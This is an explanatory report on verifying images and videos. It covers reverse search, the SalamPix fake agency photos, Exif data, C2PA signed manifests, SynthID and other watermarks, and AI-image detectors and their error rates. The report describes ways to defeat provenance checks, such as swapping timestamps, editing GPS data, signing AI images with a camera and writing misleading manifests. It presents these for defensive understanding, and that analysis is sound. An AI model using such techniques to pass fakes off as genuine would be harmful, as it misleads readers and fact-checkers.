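Finding the original is hardest for videos. Yu and colleagues took 16 frames from each of their manipulated videos and submitted them to Google Lens, Google's visual search tool. The results, up to 160 links per video, included the source video only 26% of the time. They attribute this to search engines indexing thumbnails and cover images but not reliably indexing the frames inside a video. In June 2025, Iranian state television aired unrelated footage of missiles exploding over the sea in its coverage of the conflict with Israel. RFE/RL found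 an earlier upload by searching for the video's thumbnail, and the indexing of thumbnails may help explain why this case was easier.

Searching with words can do considerably better. When GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model from the first half of 2026, wrote queries about the people, places and events in the frames, it found the source 60% of the time while examining at most six videos. The weakest model found it 23% of the time, so success depends heavily on which model writes the queries. A verifier who gets nothing from Lens should at least search a video site using a description of the scene.

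Word searches can mislead when media is miscaptioned. *XFacta* (2025) tested ways of giving evidence to GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. When the caption described a real event, searching for the caption returned ample support for it but nothing about the picture, and the model sometimes changed a correct verdict of "fake". Searching with the image and reading the text of the pages that contained it worked better.

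The pages that a reverse image search returns may repeat the false caption, and so may the "AI overview", a generated summary that Google Lens sometimes displays above its results. For *Google Lens’s AI overviews shared misleading information about images* (2025), Full Fact's fact-checkers used Lens to search for stills from videos they had already debunked. For at least ten clips, the overview failed to recognise inauthentic content or made other false claims about it, and for four it repeated the claim from social media. One video, shared as footage of asylum seekers arriving at Dover, appears to show a beach in Goa, India, but the overview described "a group of people gathered on Dover Beach".

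The overviews also changed from one search to the next. For two stills taken moments apart from the same clip of the video game Arma 3, one overview described an air-defence gun and the other a SpaceX rocket launch.

Google reproduced some of the errors and blamed the search results rather than the summaries. Google said its visual search had found social media posts that paired the matching picture with false information, and the summaries drew on those posts. If so, a better summariser would not be enough, because once a clip goes viral, the pages with the false caption can easily outnumber the page with the true one.

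Dates can resolve this problem. Another overview wrongly identified a still from May 2024 footage of a plane leaving Heathrow as the Air India plane that crashed on 12 June 2025. No page from May 2024 could have linked the footage to the crash, so a single reliably dated copy from that month outweighs any number of posts from the week of the disaster.

### SalamPix and the chain of agencies

Copies of a picture on reputable sites can all come from one bad source, even though they seem safer than copies on social media. In late February and March 2026, European news outlets published pictures of the Iran war from an Iranian agency called SalamPix. SalamPix had supplied them to Abaca Press, an established French photo agency, which passed them to the German agencies dpa Picture Alliance, ddp and Imago. They also reached ANP, the largest Dutch news agency. The magazine Der Spiegel got its pictures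 through the German agencies, and the broadcaster RTL Nieuws got its pictures through ANP. Baig and Kietzmann (2026) trace these routes in *How fake images from Iran misled media outlets*, written for the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle (DW), which had also used SalamPix pictures.

The withdrawals began when the Belgian agency Belga tipped off ANP. ANP examined the metadata and ran forensic checks, found several signs that pictures were not authentic, and removed about 1,000 SalamPix photographs from its database. It also warned RTL, which took down the three it had used. Other agencies blocked SalamPix or told their customers to withdraw its work. DW removed every SalamPix picture it had published and added corrections to the articles.

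Der Spiegel had the forensics company Neuramancer analyse five suspicious pictures. According to The Decoder's *Iranian propaganda images made with AI end up in major German media*, the company classed three as probably AI-generated: an aerial view of an Iranian aircraft carrier, a portrait of Ali Khamenei with his son Mojtaba, and an embassy building in Niger. A fourth, of an explosion in Tehran, had traces of the image generator Flux 2. An Iranian photographer admitted to supplying an agency with pictures from a platform run by the Revolutionary Guards, part of Iran's armed forces, without labelling them as such.

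*A question of trust*, Paul Melcher's analysis in Kaptur, explains that the images got past so many professionals because agencies vet a supplier once and then trust what it sends. Melcher has worked in photo licensing for more than 20 years. ANP receives around 60,000 images a day from 129 partner agencies, and DW receives 140,000. German courts have accepted this practice. Under a principle known as agency privilege, they generally shield publishers that rely on a recognised agency until those publishers have concrete reasons to doubt the material. Each organisation relied on the one before it, and none of them had its own witness in Tehran.

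SalamPix's standing as a known supplier was also weaker evidence than it seemed. DW's fact-checkers reviewed its older work and found a picture, supposedly of a protest in Mahabad in November 2022, with the deformed fingers and misaligned windows typical of AI images of that time. The agency had apparently kept its reputation for more than three years partly because nobody had checked its older pictures.

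A reverse image search in early March might have found one of these pictures in several agency databases and on the site of a major magazine. Every copy depended on what SalamPix had said about the picture, so they did not count as several confirmations. The copies showed that editors had trusted the supplier, which carries some weight, but they added no new observation of the event.

The credit line is often enough to show that two outlets used the same source. One of DW's examples, an image of a street in Tehran after a supposed missile strike, is credited to "SalamPix/ABACA", and any two outlets with that credit have one source between them. Where the credits are missing, identical framing indicates a shared source, because two photographers never take exactly the same picture. The café's photographs of Netanyahu were valuable because they were different pictures, taken with someone else's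 camera.

ANP removed 1,000 photographs because it blocked their supplier, not because it judged each picture, so the removal doesn't show that all of them were fake. Neuramancer found no sign of fakery in the fifth picture it examined, of Iranian schoolgirls. A SalamPix credit is a good reason to look for another source, but it can't prove that a particular photograph is false.

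## Metadata, signed credentials and watermarks

A credit line such as "SalamPix/ABACA" appears beside a picture, so anyone who reposts the picture can leave it out. Files can also carry information about their origin inside them. Ordinary metadata is unprotected data that cameras and programs write into a file. A signed credential is metadata with a cryptographic signature meant to expose later changes. A watermark is a faint pattern in the pixels or the sound. These three differ mainly in who can write them and what destroys them, which determines how much an assistant can conclude from finding one or finding none.

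### Exif data

Most cameras and phones store Exif (Exchangeable Image File Format) data in every photograph. It usually includes the camera model, the date and time, the exposure settings and sometimes the GPS coordinates. Free software can change any of these fields, and the change may leave no record in the file.

If the date and coordinates in a photograph's metadata agree with the caption, they support it only weakly, because a careful forger would make them agree too. A conflict is more informative, because someone who passes off an old picture as new may not think to edit the date. An Exif date two years before the event is a good reason to doubt the caption, though not proof, since camera clocks can be wrong and people sometimes alter dates on purpose. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), a study for Microsoft, describes how an attacker could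 backdate an authentic picture of a current event to make it look like old news, or give a picture of a past disaster a recent date to cause alarm.

Missing Exif data means almost nothing, because some social networks remove it from uploads and a screenshot doesn't copy it. Exif data is therefore most useful to someone who gets the file from a supplier, as the Dutch agency ANP did with the SalamPix pictures, and least useful for a picture that has already gone viral.

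### How a signed manifest works

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose participants include Adobe, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, publishes a standard for metadata that people can't quietly rewrite. The public knows it as Content Credentials. The signed block of data is a manifest, and a camera, editing program or AI generator makes one in these steps:

1. It writes assertions, which are statements about the file, such as which device or software made it, what edits followed and whether a generative model was involved.
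2. It computes a hash, a short string calculated from the file's bytes. Changing a single byte gives a different hash.
3. It signs the assertions and the hash with a secret key, and attaches a certificate that names the key's owner.
4. It may also obtain a signed date from an outside timestamp authority.

A validator, such as the Content Credentials Verify website, checks the signature, looks for the signer on a list of trusted signers, then computes the hash again and compares it with the one in the manifest.

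If every check succeeds, the file should be the one the signer signed, with the signer's original assertions. It still depends on the signer whether those assertions are true and whether the picture shows what its caption claims. If SalamPix had signed its pictures with a trusted certificate, they would all have passed, and the manifests would have shown that they came from SalamPix, which the agencies already knew.

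A failed check means that something doesn't match, which can happen for many innocent reasons. Recompressing a picture or converting it to another format changes the hash even if the picture looks identical (Nemecek, He and colleagues, 2026, *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*). Certificates also expire. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an image from a pilot programme run by Arizona's secretary of state, which passed validation in January 2025 and failed a year later, although nobody had changed the file.

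Most files have no manifest, because many cameras and generators never make one, screenshots don't preserve it and some platforms strip it. A missing manifest is therefore nearly as uninformative as missing Exif data. Young and colleagues worry that people will read more into a missing manifest before it becomes more informative. As credentials become common, viewers may start to distrust authentic pictures that lack them, including those from people who document human rights abuses with whatever phone they have.

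### What an attacker can change

Golaszewski and colleagues, most of them at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, describe their work as the first comprehensive independent security analysis of C2PA. They found that the standard leaves some information unprotected and allows validators to skip some checks, but they found no fault with the underlying cryptography.

The date is one example. In C2PA the signature protects the media and the timestamp protects the signature, but nothing in the signed data refers to the timestamp, so someone can remove it and attach another. The researchers did this to an image, and validators displayed the altered date without warning that it might not be the original. A date in a manifest is therefore weaker evidence than the date of the BBC's Tianjin upload, which YouTube recorded and the people who reposted the clip could not change.

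Location data has a similar weakness. The standard lets a manufacturer exclude parts of a file from the hash, so that a photographer can later delete private details without breaking the signature. Google's Pixel 10 Pro phone put GPS data in this excluded range. The researchers changed the coordinates in a signed Pixel photograph, and the validator Proofmode Verify accepted the file and displayed the false location. For a question like "was this taken in Tehran?", the signed file was no more reliable than ordinary Exif data.

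In the most worrying case, Adam Horshack showed that a Nikon Z6 III could be made to sign an AI-generated image. Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025, but months later Adobe's Inspect tool still reported the signature on the image as valid. Another validator, Verifieddit, reported it as invalid, and neither tool mentioned the revocation. Both had passed C2PA's conformance programme, which relies largely on what companies report about their products and doesn't examine source code. The C2PA standard makes checking for revoked certificates optional, for privacy reasons, and forbids downloadable lists of revoked certificates. Golaszewski and colleagues argue that such lists would protect privacy better than the method the standard permits.

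Young and colleagues had imagined almost the same attack. In their scenario, someone makes an AI image, strips its manifest and watermark, takes a screen capture of it, and signs the capture with a stolen certificate, asserting that a camera took it. They propose that validators keep their lists of trusted signers up to date. In the Nikon case, that remedy failed in two tools that people use.

Cameras and computers are harder to secure than data centres. The owner of a personal computer can replace or modify any program on it, including the one that writes manifests. Phones are better protected, and a company's own signing service is the most secure. Since version 2.3 of the standard, certificates can indicate how secure the signing device is, but validators have no agreed way to show this to users.

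People can mislead viewers with signed credentials without attacking the software. If someone photographs a screen showing an AI image, the camera can sign an accurate assertion that it captured the picture.

Golaszewski and colleagues conclude that nobody should yet rely on C2PA for high-stakes uses such as journalism or legal evidence. Version 2.3 and the Pixel 10 Pro adopted some of their suggestions, but version 2.4, from April 2026, addressed none of their remaining concerns. Their conclusion is persuasive for manifests that are supposed to prove a camera took a picture at a certain time and place. It is less persuasive for a manifest in which OpenAI or Google declares that its own AI made the image, because someone passing off a fake as real has no reason to forge that. (Someone who wants a real picture to look synthetic does.)

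### How a watermark works

A watermark is in the content itself, so stripping the metadata leaves it intact. Google introduced SynthID in 2023 and says it had marked more than 20 billion items by November 2025. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel et al., 2025) describes an encoder that adds the watermark to the finished picture and a matching decoder that looks for it later. Because the picture is already finished, the encoder can serve any generator. Google also has to decide how strong a signal must be to count as positive, and when the system should return no verdict.

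Pixel Seal, an openly available watermark from Meta, shows how such a decision works. Its encoder hides a string of 256 ones and zeros in the picture. The decoder then tries to read the string back, and the result is a simple fraction:

bit accuracy = bits read correctly / 256

In a picture with no watermark, the decoder gets about half the bits right by chance. Nemecek and colleagues counted a watermark as present if the decoder got at least 192 of the 256 bits (75%) right. If each bit were a coin flip, an unmarked picture would reach that threshold less than once in a quadrillion tries. Real decoders may not behave exactly like coin flips, but in 500 unmarked images the decoder got an average of 50.2% of the bits right, and no image reached the threshold. An accidental match is therefore a very unlikely explanation for a positive result, at least with this watermark.

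In the same experiment, the researchers watermarked 500 AI images and damaged copies of them in three ways to test how well the watermark survives ordinary handling. The lowest share of watermark bits still correct in any image was 97.3% after JPEG compression at quality 80, 90.2% after a 10% crop and a resize, and 90.6% after a simulated screenshot, which combined shrinking, compression and enlarging. Every image-search method had trouble with screenshots, so a watermark may still identify a picture when nobody can find an earlier copy.

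Heavier cropping can prevent a detector from finding a watermark. In July 2026 Meta released a public preview of a tool that looks for Content Seal, the watermark in every picture from its Muse Image generator. *Meta AI image detector fails to identify some of its own cropped AI images* (Vyas and Davis, 2026) reports that Reuters tested the tool on 40 Muse Image pictures. It recognised all 40 originals but missed 55% of them after journalists cropped them to between a third and a half of their original size. Meta replied that the tool was a preview and that heavy cropping might remove the signal.

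Such a miss rate limits what a negative result can show. Suppose a heavily cropped picture is as likely as not to have come from Muse Image, and Meta's tool finds nothing. At Reuters's rate, this happens with 55% of the pictures that Muse Image made, and presumably with all the others. The likelihood ratio is 0.55, so the probability that Muse Image made the picture falls only from 50% to about 35%. (Forty images is a small sample, so the true figure could be some way off.)

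That calculation assumes the user has asked about the right generator, and many generators add no watermark. Nemecek and colleagues cite an audit in which only 38% of AI image generators had adequate watermarking. People have also built tools that they say remove SynthID, and EBU Spotlight (2026), a European Broadcasting Union site, found that Google's checker missed an AI image that had been photographed on a screen. When a decoder finds no watermark, the result doesn't show whether the picture never had one or has lost it.

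A positive result also means less than many users assume. According to Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio*, a SynthID detection means that Google's AI created or edited all or part of the item. The item could therefore be an invented scene or a real photograph from which someone has erased a lamp post.

### The McConnell picture

The American senator Mitch McConnell went to hospital after an emergency call on 14 June 2026 and then largely disappeared from public view. In early July, a picture that seemed to show him in a hospital bed, covered in tubes, spread on Reddit and X. Payne (2026) reports in *FAKE Photo Of Mitch McConnell On Life Support Was Generated Using OpenAI* that Lead Stories checked the picture with OpenAI's verification page, which found a SynthID watermark. Payne also noted that some tubes merged into one another and connected to nothing, and found no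 credible news report that McConnell was on life support.

The watermark survived repeated screenshots, according to TNW's *Google’s SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake* (2026). Reverse image search would have helped little because the picture was so new.

The headline could mislead people about which tool to use, though. SynthID is Google's technology, but OpenAI began embedding it in its own images in May 2026, and the McConnell picture came from OpenAI. According to Google's help page, Gemini can recognise only content from Google's own AI tools. A user who asked Gemini about the picture should therefore have got a negative result, even though the picture contained a SynthID watermark.

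The other public checkers are just as restricted, as EBU Spotlight's survey after the summer of 2026 shows:

| Checker | Signals it reads | Media | Whose AI content it can recognise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google (Gemini, Chrome, Search) | SynthID; Gemini also reads Content Credentials | Images, video, audio | Google's, by watermark |
| OpenAI verification page | SynthID, Content Credentials | Images, audio | OpenAI's |
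| Meta (preview) | Content Seal | Images, video, audio | Meta's |
| TikTok (preview) | Invisible watermarks, Content Credentials | Images, video | ByteDance's, including CapCut |

A reliable negative result therefore requires several separate checks, and even then covers only these companies. OpenAI's tool will also miss images made before the company adopted watermarks. An assistant that has tried only one checker should say which one, because a user will probably take "no watermark found" to mean "not AI".

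Fact-checkers have quickly come to depend on SynthID. Snopes, which also used it on the McConnell picture, includes it in practically all its stories about fake images because it is convenient, but doesn't recommend relying on it alone. In September, Full Fact used the watermark to expose another OpenAI picture, which showed the British home secretary wearing a keffiyeh as a hijab, in *AI image of Shabana Mahmood wearing keffiyeh headscarf circulating online* (2026).

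Authentic pictures don't benefit in the same way. When McConnell's office later published a photograph of him, people suspected that it was AI-made too. The version on his website showed only the corner of a newspaper, and an expert told PolitiFact that this appeared to be a crop of a larger image. A watermark checker couldn't have shown that the photograph was real, because it would also find nothing in a fake from a generator that doesn't add watermarks.

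### When the checker gives the wrong answer

On 22 January 2026, the White House posted a picture on X of the activist Nekima Levy Armstrong in tears during her arrest. Journalists at The Intercept used Gemini to check the picture for a SynthID watermark (*Google's AI Detection Tool Can't Decide if Its Own AI Made Doctored Photo*, 2026). Gemini's first answer was that the picture had the watermark and that Google's AI had probably generated or modified all or part of it. The Intercept published a story based on that answer.

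Google's spokesperson couldn't reproduce the result and asked the journalists to try again. This time Gemini didn't mention SynthID and called the picture "an authentic photograph". It also described Levy Armstrong as stoic, although the picture showed her crying. On a third attempt, less than an hour later, Gemini reported that SynthID had found no sign of Google's AI. Google never explained the discrepancy.

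The Intercept could not establish whether the first answer was a false alarm or the third a miss, but there was never much doubt that somebody had altered the picture. Kristi Noem, then homeland security secretary, had posted the same scene less than an hour earlier, and in her version Levy Armstrong was composed. Levy Armstrong's lawyer, who had been present, said she had not cried. The White House did not dispute the alteration and called the picture a meme. The earlier copy and the lawyer's account established the alteration when the watermark check could not, leaving only the name of the AI tool uncertain.

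Lead Stories later isolated one way Gemini goes wrong. For *Google Gemini SynthID AI Watermark Detector Appears To Mix Up Results*, Schenk (2026) used Gemini to make a picture and a short video of a confused robot, and used a phone to photograph and film a confused-looking fact-checker. He then opened four chats and uploaded one real and one AI-made item to each, in different orders, asking about the watermark each time. In every chat, Gemini repeated its first result for the second file, so it missed the watermark in AI-made items uploaded second and reported one in real items uploaded second.

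Other Lead Stories staff reproduced the fault with different files, and Google confirmed on 16 July 2026 that it had released a fix worldwide. Schenk confirmed the fix in his own tests. Before it was released, he had advised starting a new chat for every item, which is still an easy precaution. The fault doesn't obviously explain The Intercept's experience, because Gemini's first answer there gave different results for different files in the same chat.

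Schenk suspects the problem arose because Google put the checker inside a chatbot, whereas OpenAI's is a separate web page. A graphic showed Gemini contacting the tool each time, so the error probably occurred between the tool and the reply. Every assistant that calls outside tools carries this risk. Even with a nearly perfect watermark decoder, the user can still get a wrong answer if the chatbot attaches the result to the wrong file or replies without running the check. Showing the tool's own output with the file name would let users notice such errors.

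Full Fact (2026) reported on 21 October that Google's SynthID checker had classed five pictures shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI, although the people who posted them said they weren't. Google updated the tool after the investigation, which suggests it accepted that something was wrong with at least some of the results.

The politicians' denials don't completely settle whether AI was used. Young and colleagues note that photo apps can apply AI touch-ups automatically, without users realising it. A politician could sincerely deny using AI on a picture that an app had sharpened, and a watermark from that app would be technically correct. To a voter, however, "made or edited with AI" under a picture of a politician at an event suggests that the event didn't happen. Five pictures also aren't enough to work out an error rate, since nobody knows how many others the tool classed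 correctly. But when an otherwise ordinary photograph tests positive, people should now ask what the AI changed before calling the picture fake.

### Using a manifest and a watermark together

A manifest is detailed but easy to remove from a file. Engineers can make it recoverable by storing a copy on a server and using a watermark in the file as a pointer to that copy. The watermark holds little information, but it is harder to remove, so someone who finds a file without its manifest can use the watermark to recover the file's history.

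Young and colleagues worked out when such a system justifies high confidence. They assumed favourable conditions, in which a secure online service generates the file, signs its manifest, adds a watermark and stores a fingerprint of the kind that image search uses. The manifest check can give three different results, and the watermark and fingerprint checks five each. Allowing for attacks and errors, the researchers list 60 combinations of results that could occur. Only 20 justify high confidence, and all 20 come down to two situations:

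- The file has a valid manifest, and its hash matches the file.
- The watermark leads to a stored manifest, and the hash in that manifest matches the file.

The figure of 20 out of 60 counts possible combinations, some of which may be very rare, so it is not a success rate. Young and colleagues expect most files to have no usable signal until C2PA is more widespread. A fingerprint match alone never qualifies, because different pictures can share a fingerprint and a small edit can change a picture's meaning without changing its fingerprint.

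Both situations require a matching hash, which probably excludes most viral pictures, because sharing usually involves compression, resizing or a screenshot, and each of these changes the bytes. The watermark may survive and lead to the right manifest, but the hash will no longer match, so the result drops to low confidence. By this standard, even the SynthID result for the McConnell picture would be low-confidence.

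The standard suits its purpose of establishing that a file is exactly what somebody signed. A fact-checker who wants to know whether AI generated the senator's hospital bed doesn't need an exact copy, and a surviving watermark is good evidence that it did. Young and colleagues nevertheless recommend that public tools consider showing only high-confidence results and leaving the rest to forensic specialists.

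If someone makes one trivial change to a real photograph with an AI tool, a simple watermark checker reports only that AI was used, and the user may assume the whole picture is fake. A full manifest can include a thumbnail of the original and mark the edited area, so the user can see that the change doesn't matter. Microsoft co-founded C2PA and has an interest in presenting manifests as the solution, but the pictures in Full Fact's investigation suggest that the problem is real.

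### When the two disagree

A validator checks the signature on a file's metadata, a watermark decoder reads its pixels, and neither takes account of the other's result. Nemecek and colleagues showed that the two results can conflict. They generated 500 images with the open model Stable Diffusion XL, added the Pixel Seal watermark and signed each image twice. One manifest declared that a generative model had created the image. The other recorded an edit in a program called "PhotoEditor/2.0" and left out the field that discloses AI origin. C2PA permits that omission, so the researchers didn't need to forge a signature or steal a key.

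All 500 images with the misleading manifest passed the cryptographic checks while their pixels still contained the AI watermark. The researchers submitted one such image to the Content Credentials Verify website, which displayed it as human-edited and did not mention AI. The site's only warning was that it didn't recognise the certificate's issuer, because the researchers had made the certificate themselves. A certificate from a recognised issuer would have removed the warning.

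Their solution is to run both checks and compare the results:

| | AI watermark found | No watermark found |
|---|---|---|
| Valid manifest that declares AI | The two signals agree | Only the manifest indicates AI |
| Valid manifest that doesn't mention AI | Contradiction | Only the manifest is available |
| No valid manifest | Only the watermark is available | No signal |

This procedure correctly sorted all 3,500 test images, including 1,500 that the researchers had compressed, cropped or put through the simulated screenshot before signing. The perfect score is limited evidence, because the researchers controlled both the signing and the watermark, and nobody tried to remove either. With a weaker watermark or a determined attacker, only the misleading manifest would remain, and comparing the two would reveal no problem.

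The experiment still supports treating a missing AI declaration in a manifest as missing information. The misleading manifest contained no denial that AI made the picture, but it listed an edit and omitted the origin, leaving the reader to assume that a person had made it. An assistant should therefore look for a watermark before describing anything as human-made. If there is one, it is better evidence of whether AI was involved, because the person who signs a manifest can choose what to declare.

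### Support and labelling laws

More devices can now sign the pictures they make, and more tools can read those credentials. Young and colleagues list the Google Pixel 10, Nikon Z6 III, Leica M11-P and Canon EOS R1 among the products that can sign photographs. Tech Newsday's *Google scales AI detection efforts with AI watermarking tech SynthID* reports that Google is extending this to video on Pixel 8, 9 and 10 phones. Support is weaker on social networks, where some still strip manifests and those that display them do so in very different ways. EBU Spotlight reports that the European Union has required labels on AI-generated or AI-modified content since 2 August 2026. According to Young and colleagues, the law requires AI companies to mark their output in a machine-readable form as far as is technically feasible, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of global revenue, whichever is higher.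 They also reported in January 2026 that California would require AI companies to embed hidden disclosures and publish a checking tool from August 2026, large platforms to detect and display provenance data from January 2027, and new cameras to offer it from 2028. At that time, China and South Korea already required labels, and India had proposed them.

Some of these rules could make matters worse. California calls for disclosures that are "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", a standard that Young and colleagues think current technology can't meet. The state's rule for platforms covers any data in a widely adopted format, so platforms might comply by displaying Exif fields, which anyone can edit, under an official-looking label.

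The duties to mark AI content also fall mainly on companies that run AI services. Young and colleagues expect malicious content from open-source models to carry no disclosure. To check that content, a verifier has to rely on tracing, corroboration and classifiers that don't need an embedded signal.

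## How AI-image detectors work and how often they are wrong

An AI-image detector looks for traces that image generators leave in the pixels, so it needs no manifest, watermark or earlier copy of the image. To build one, developers train a neural network on many pictures labeled as real or AI-made, and the network learns whatever distinguishes the two groups.

### Training on labelled pictures

Livernoche, Arodi and colleagues (2025), in *OPENFAKE*, built a collection of real and AI-made pictures for training detectors. They had an AI model caption three million real pictures from a public index of web images, then used captions as prompts for 18 image generators, which produced about 963,000 pictures of similar subjects. Matching the subjects matters because a network will use any difference that helps it separate the two groups. If all the real pictures showed protests and all the AI-made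 ones showed cats, it would learn to recognise cats rather than signs of AI generation.

Such shortcuts can be hard to notice. In *Déjà VAE*, Pandey (2026) examined Chameleon, a benchmark (a standard test collection) for detectors that uses pictures from the web. All 14,863 of its real pictures are 500 pixels wide, but only one of its 11,170 AI pictures is, so a program that checked only the width would score almost perfectly. The detectors Pandey tested gained little from this flaw because they resize or crop every picture first. Even so, a high benchmark score is weak evidence that a detector works until someone has checked the benchmark for such flaws.

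### The traces

Many detectors use patterns in a picture's frequency spectrum, which measures how strong each level of detail is, from broad areas of light and dark to the finest texture. Generators enlarge small grids of numbers into full pictures, which leaves a spectrum that differs from a natural photograph's (von Stryk and Keuper, 2026, *LAION-Mobile*). The difference is often in the finest detail, which compression and blurring remove first. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Fit for Purpose?*, compared political images from social media with those in laboratory collections and found that the spectra differed between the two sources for both real and fake images. A detector trained on laboratory collections may therefore use the wrong patterns when judging images from social media.

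Other detectors look for traces of an autoencoder, a pair of networks that compress a picture and rebuild it. Many generators create a picture in compressed form, then use the autoencoder's second half, the decoder, to turn it into pixels. Passing the finished picture through the same autoencoder barely changes it, whereas a photograph changes more because that decoder didn't produce it.

This works well if the detector has the right decoder. Pandey set the threshold so that the test wrongly flagged 5% of real photographs. At that threshold, the exact decoders of four versions of the generator Stable Diffusion caught 94–100% of their own pictures, while nearly identical decoders caught only 7–42%. For Stable Diffusion XL, two official versions of one autoencoder caught 7% and 100% of the same pictures, though their settings differed only slightly. Companies such as Midjourney don't publish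 how their generators are built, so a verifier often can't know which decoder to try.

A third kind of detector starts from a large general-purpose vision model, such as OpenAI's CLIP, which matches images with captions. The vision model converts each picture into an embedding, the same kind of list of numbers that image search uses, and a small classifier learns to tell the embeddings of real pictures from those of AI-made ones. These detectors can work better on altered pictures. When Pandey shrank pictures and saved them again as JPEGs, or blurred them slightly, detectors trained on autoencoder traces caught 19 to 27 percentage points fewer AI pictures, while SimLBR, which uses a general-purpose vision model, caught at most 8 points fewer.

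### From a score to a verdict

The network's raw output, z, can be any number. A standard formula squeezes it into a score between 0 and 1:

score = 1 / (1 + e^−z)

A z of 0 gives a score of 0.5, and a z of 3.5 gives 0.97. Whoever runs the detector then chooses a threshold and treats every picture that scores above it as AI-made. Raising the threshold reduces false positives but increases false negatives. On GenImage, another common benchmark, SimLBR caught 85.3% of AI pictures with a threshold that allowed 5% false positives, and 74.2% with one that allowed 1%.

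Detectors set to produce few false positives miss many more fakes when the material is difficult. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) tested a detection system on images and videos shared online in 2024. At a 1% false-positive rate, it caught 58% of the fake images and only 24% of the fake videos.

Many detectors use a threshold of 0.5 by default. *Your AI-Generated Image Detector Can Secretly Achieve SOTA Accuracy, If Calibrated* (Yang, Goenawan and colleagues, 2026) shows why 0.5 stops being the best threshold when the pictures differ from those in training. Pictures from an unfamiliar generator have fewer of the traces the network learned, so their raw outputs tend to be lower. Suppose a typical fake from a familiar generator has a raw output z of 2, which gives a score of 0.88, and the outputs for a new generator are 3 lower. A typical fake from the new generator then scores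 0.27 and is classified as real.

If the outputs for all the new fakes shift by about the same amount, moving the threshold corrects the problem. Yang and colleagues use a small sample of the new material, which need not be labeled, to estimate how far to move it. This is practical for a platform that checks thousands of uploads, but a person with one viral picture has no such sample.

Moving the threshold can also hide how bad a detector is. Von Stryk and Keuper ran twelve research detectors on photographs whose metadata named a smartphone (9,115 photographs in most cases). They set each detector's threshold at the point where false positives and false negatives were equally common on a test collection. With a threshold from a collection of older AI images, a CLIP-based detector called UnivFD flagged 0.2% of the phone photographs, but it caught essentially none of the fakes in a 2026 collection.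 With a threshold from the 2026 collection, it flagged 39.1% of the same photographs.

No threshold could have rescued these detectors. A common measure of a detector's ability to separate real from fake is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen fake scores higher than a randomly chosen real picture. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. On the 2026 collection, the best of the twelve reached 0.624, and five did worse than guessing. (Eleven of the twelve are published research models. The other, which reached the 0.624, is the researchers' own variant of one of them. Companies that keep retraining their detectors should do better.)

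### Why 0.97 need not mean 97%

The formula always produces a number that looks like a probability. A score of 0.97 is a probability only if 97% of the pictures that get it are AI-made. That may be roughly true of pictures like those in the training collection, but it is less certain for others. Developers often train on equal numbers of real and AI-made pictures, while the mix that people ask about may be quite different. The training collection may also lack pictures from the same generator or with the same kind of compression.

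Biswas (2026), in *The Calibrated Deepfake Trust Score (CDTS)*, tested three detectors trained to spot swapped faces. The worse a detector was at separating real from fake for a given generator, the further its scores were from true probabilities. The correlation between how well a detector separated the two and how far off its scores were was between −0.95 and −0.98. Scores are therefore least trustworthy for unfamiliar generators, which are the main reason people want detectors.

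Biswas could correct the scores for any generator, even one the detector handled badly, with labelled examples from that generator. Corrections based on familiar generators failed on new ones. He also cites a study in which Postiglione, Gortner and Subrahmanian compared 95 detectors with 200 people and found that the detectors' confidence was a poor guide to whether they were right. It is safest to read a score of 0.97 as "high on this detector's scale" until somebody has checked what share of comparable pictures with that score are fake.

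### NewsGuard's test of five public tools

People who check a viral picture are more likely to use a commercial website than a research model. In late April and early May 2026, Blachez and colleagues tested five such tools for NewsGuard. They chose 15 authentic images of the Iran war from sources such as Reuters, the Associated Press and Google Earth, then made two altered versions of each with ChatGPT, Gemini or Grok. For the light edit, they asked for better lighting and a blurred background. The heavy edit changed the image's meaning, for instance by making a ship sink or putting another country's flag on a plane. They used the free or cheapest version of each tool and counted a score of 50% or more as "AI".

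| Tool | Authentic images flagged | Light edits flagged | Heavy edits flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScamAI | 6 of 15 (40%) | 93% | 80% |
| ZeroGPT | 3 of 15 (20%) | 80% | 93% |
| AI or Not | 1 of 15 (7%) | 87% | 100% |
| Hive | 0 of 15 | 27% | 60% or 73% |
| Sightengine | 0 of 15 | 27% | 33% |

The five tools made 75 judgments about the authentic images, and 10 (13.3%) were wrong. That average does not describe any single tool, since individual error rates ranged from 0% to 40%. The two tools with no false positives also missed more of the heavy edits than the others did, which would be expected if they had a higher threshold for labeling an image as AI. But AI or Not did well on both measures, so this trade-off does not fully explain the differences between the tools.

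Hive has two figures because NewsGuard's article is inconsistent. It reports that Hive caught nine of the 15 heavy edits, which is 60%, but gives a detection rate of 73.33%, which would be 11 of 15. Hive ranks fourth of the five with either figure.

Fifteen images are too few to establish that a tool has no false positives. A tool that wrongly flagged 18% of authentic images would still get 15 in a row right about 5% of the time (0.82^15 ≈ 0.05). Hive and Sightengine, which flagged none of the 15, could therefore have false-positive rates of up to about 18%. By similar reasoning, ScamAI's rate could be anywhere from roughly 16% to 68%. All the images concerned one war, and most had presumably gone through professional editing.

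Whether a detector flags a lightly edited image depends on what the flag is meant to cover. ScamAI's co-founder, Dennis Ng, told NewsGuard that his company's tool classifies a real image as AI-manipulated if it detects any AI filter. Sightengine's founder, David Lissmyr, said its base model looks for images that AI generated or heavily edited, and that more advanced models can catch lighter changes. Both policies are defensible, but a user who sees only the label "AI-generated" can't tell which policy the tool follows.

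The five tools disagreed on 35 of the 45 images, so getting a second opinion often adds confusion. A user who rejected every image flagged by at least one tool would have rejected at least six of the 15 authentic images, because ScamAI flagged six. Requiring flags from three of the five tools would have reduced that to at most one, because only three tools flagged any authentic images and one of them, AI or Not, flagged just one. The published totals don't show how many heavy edits a majority vote would have caught.

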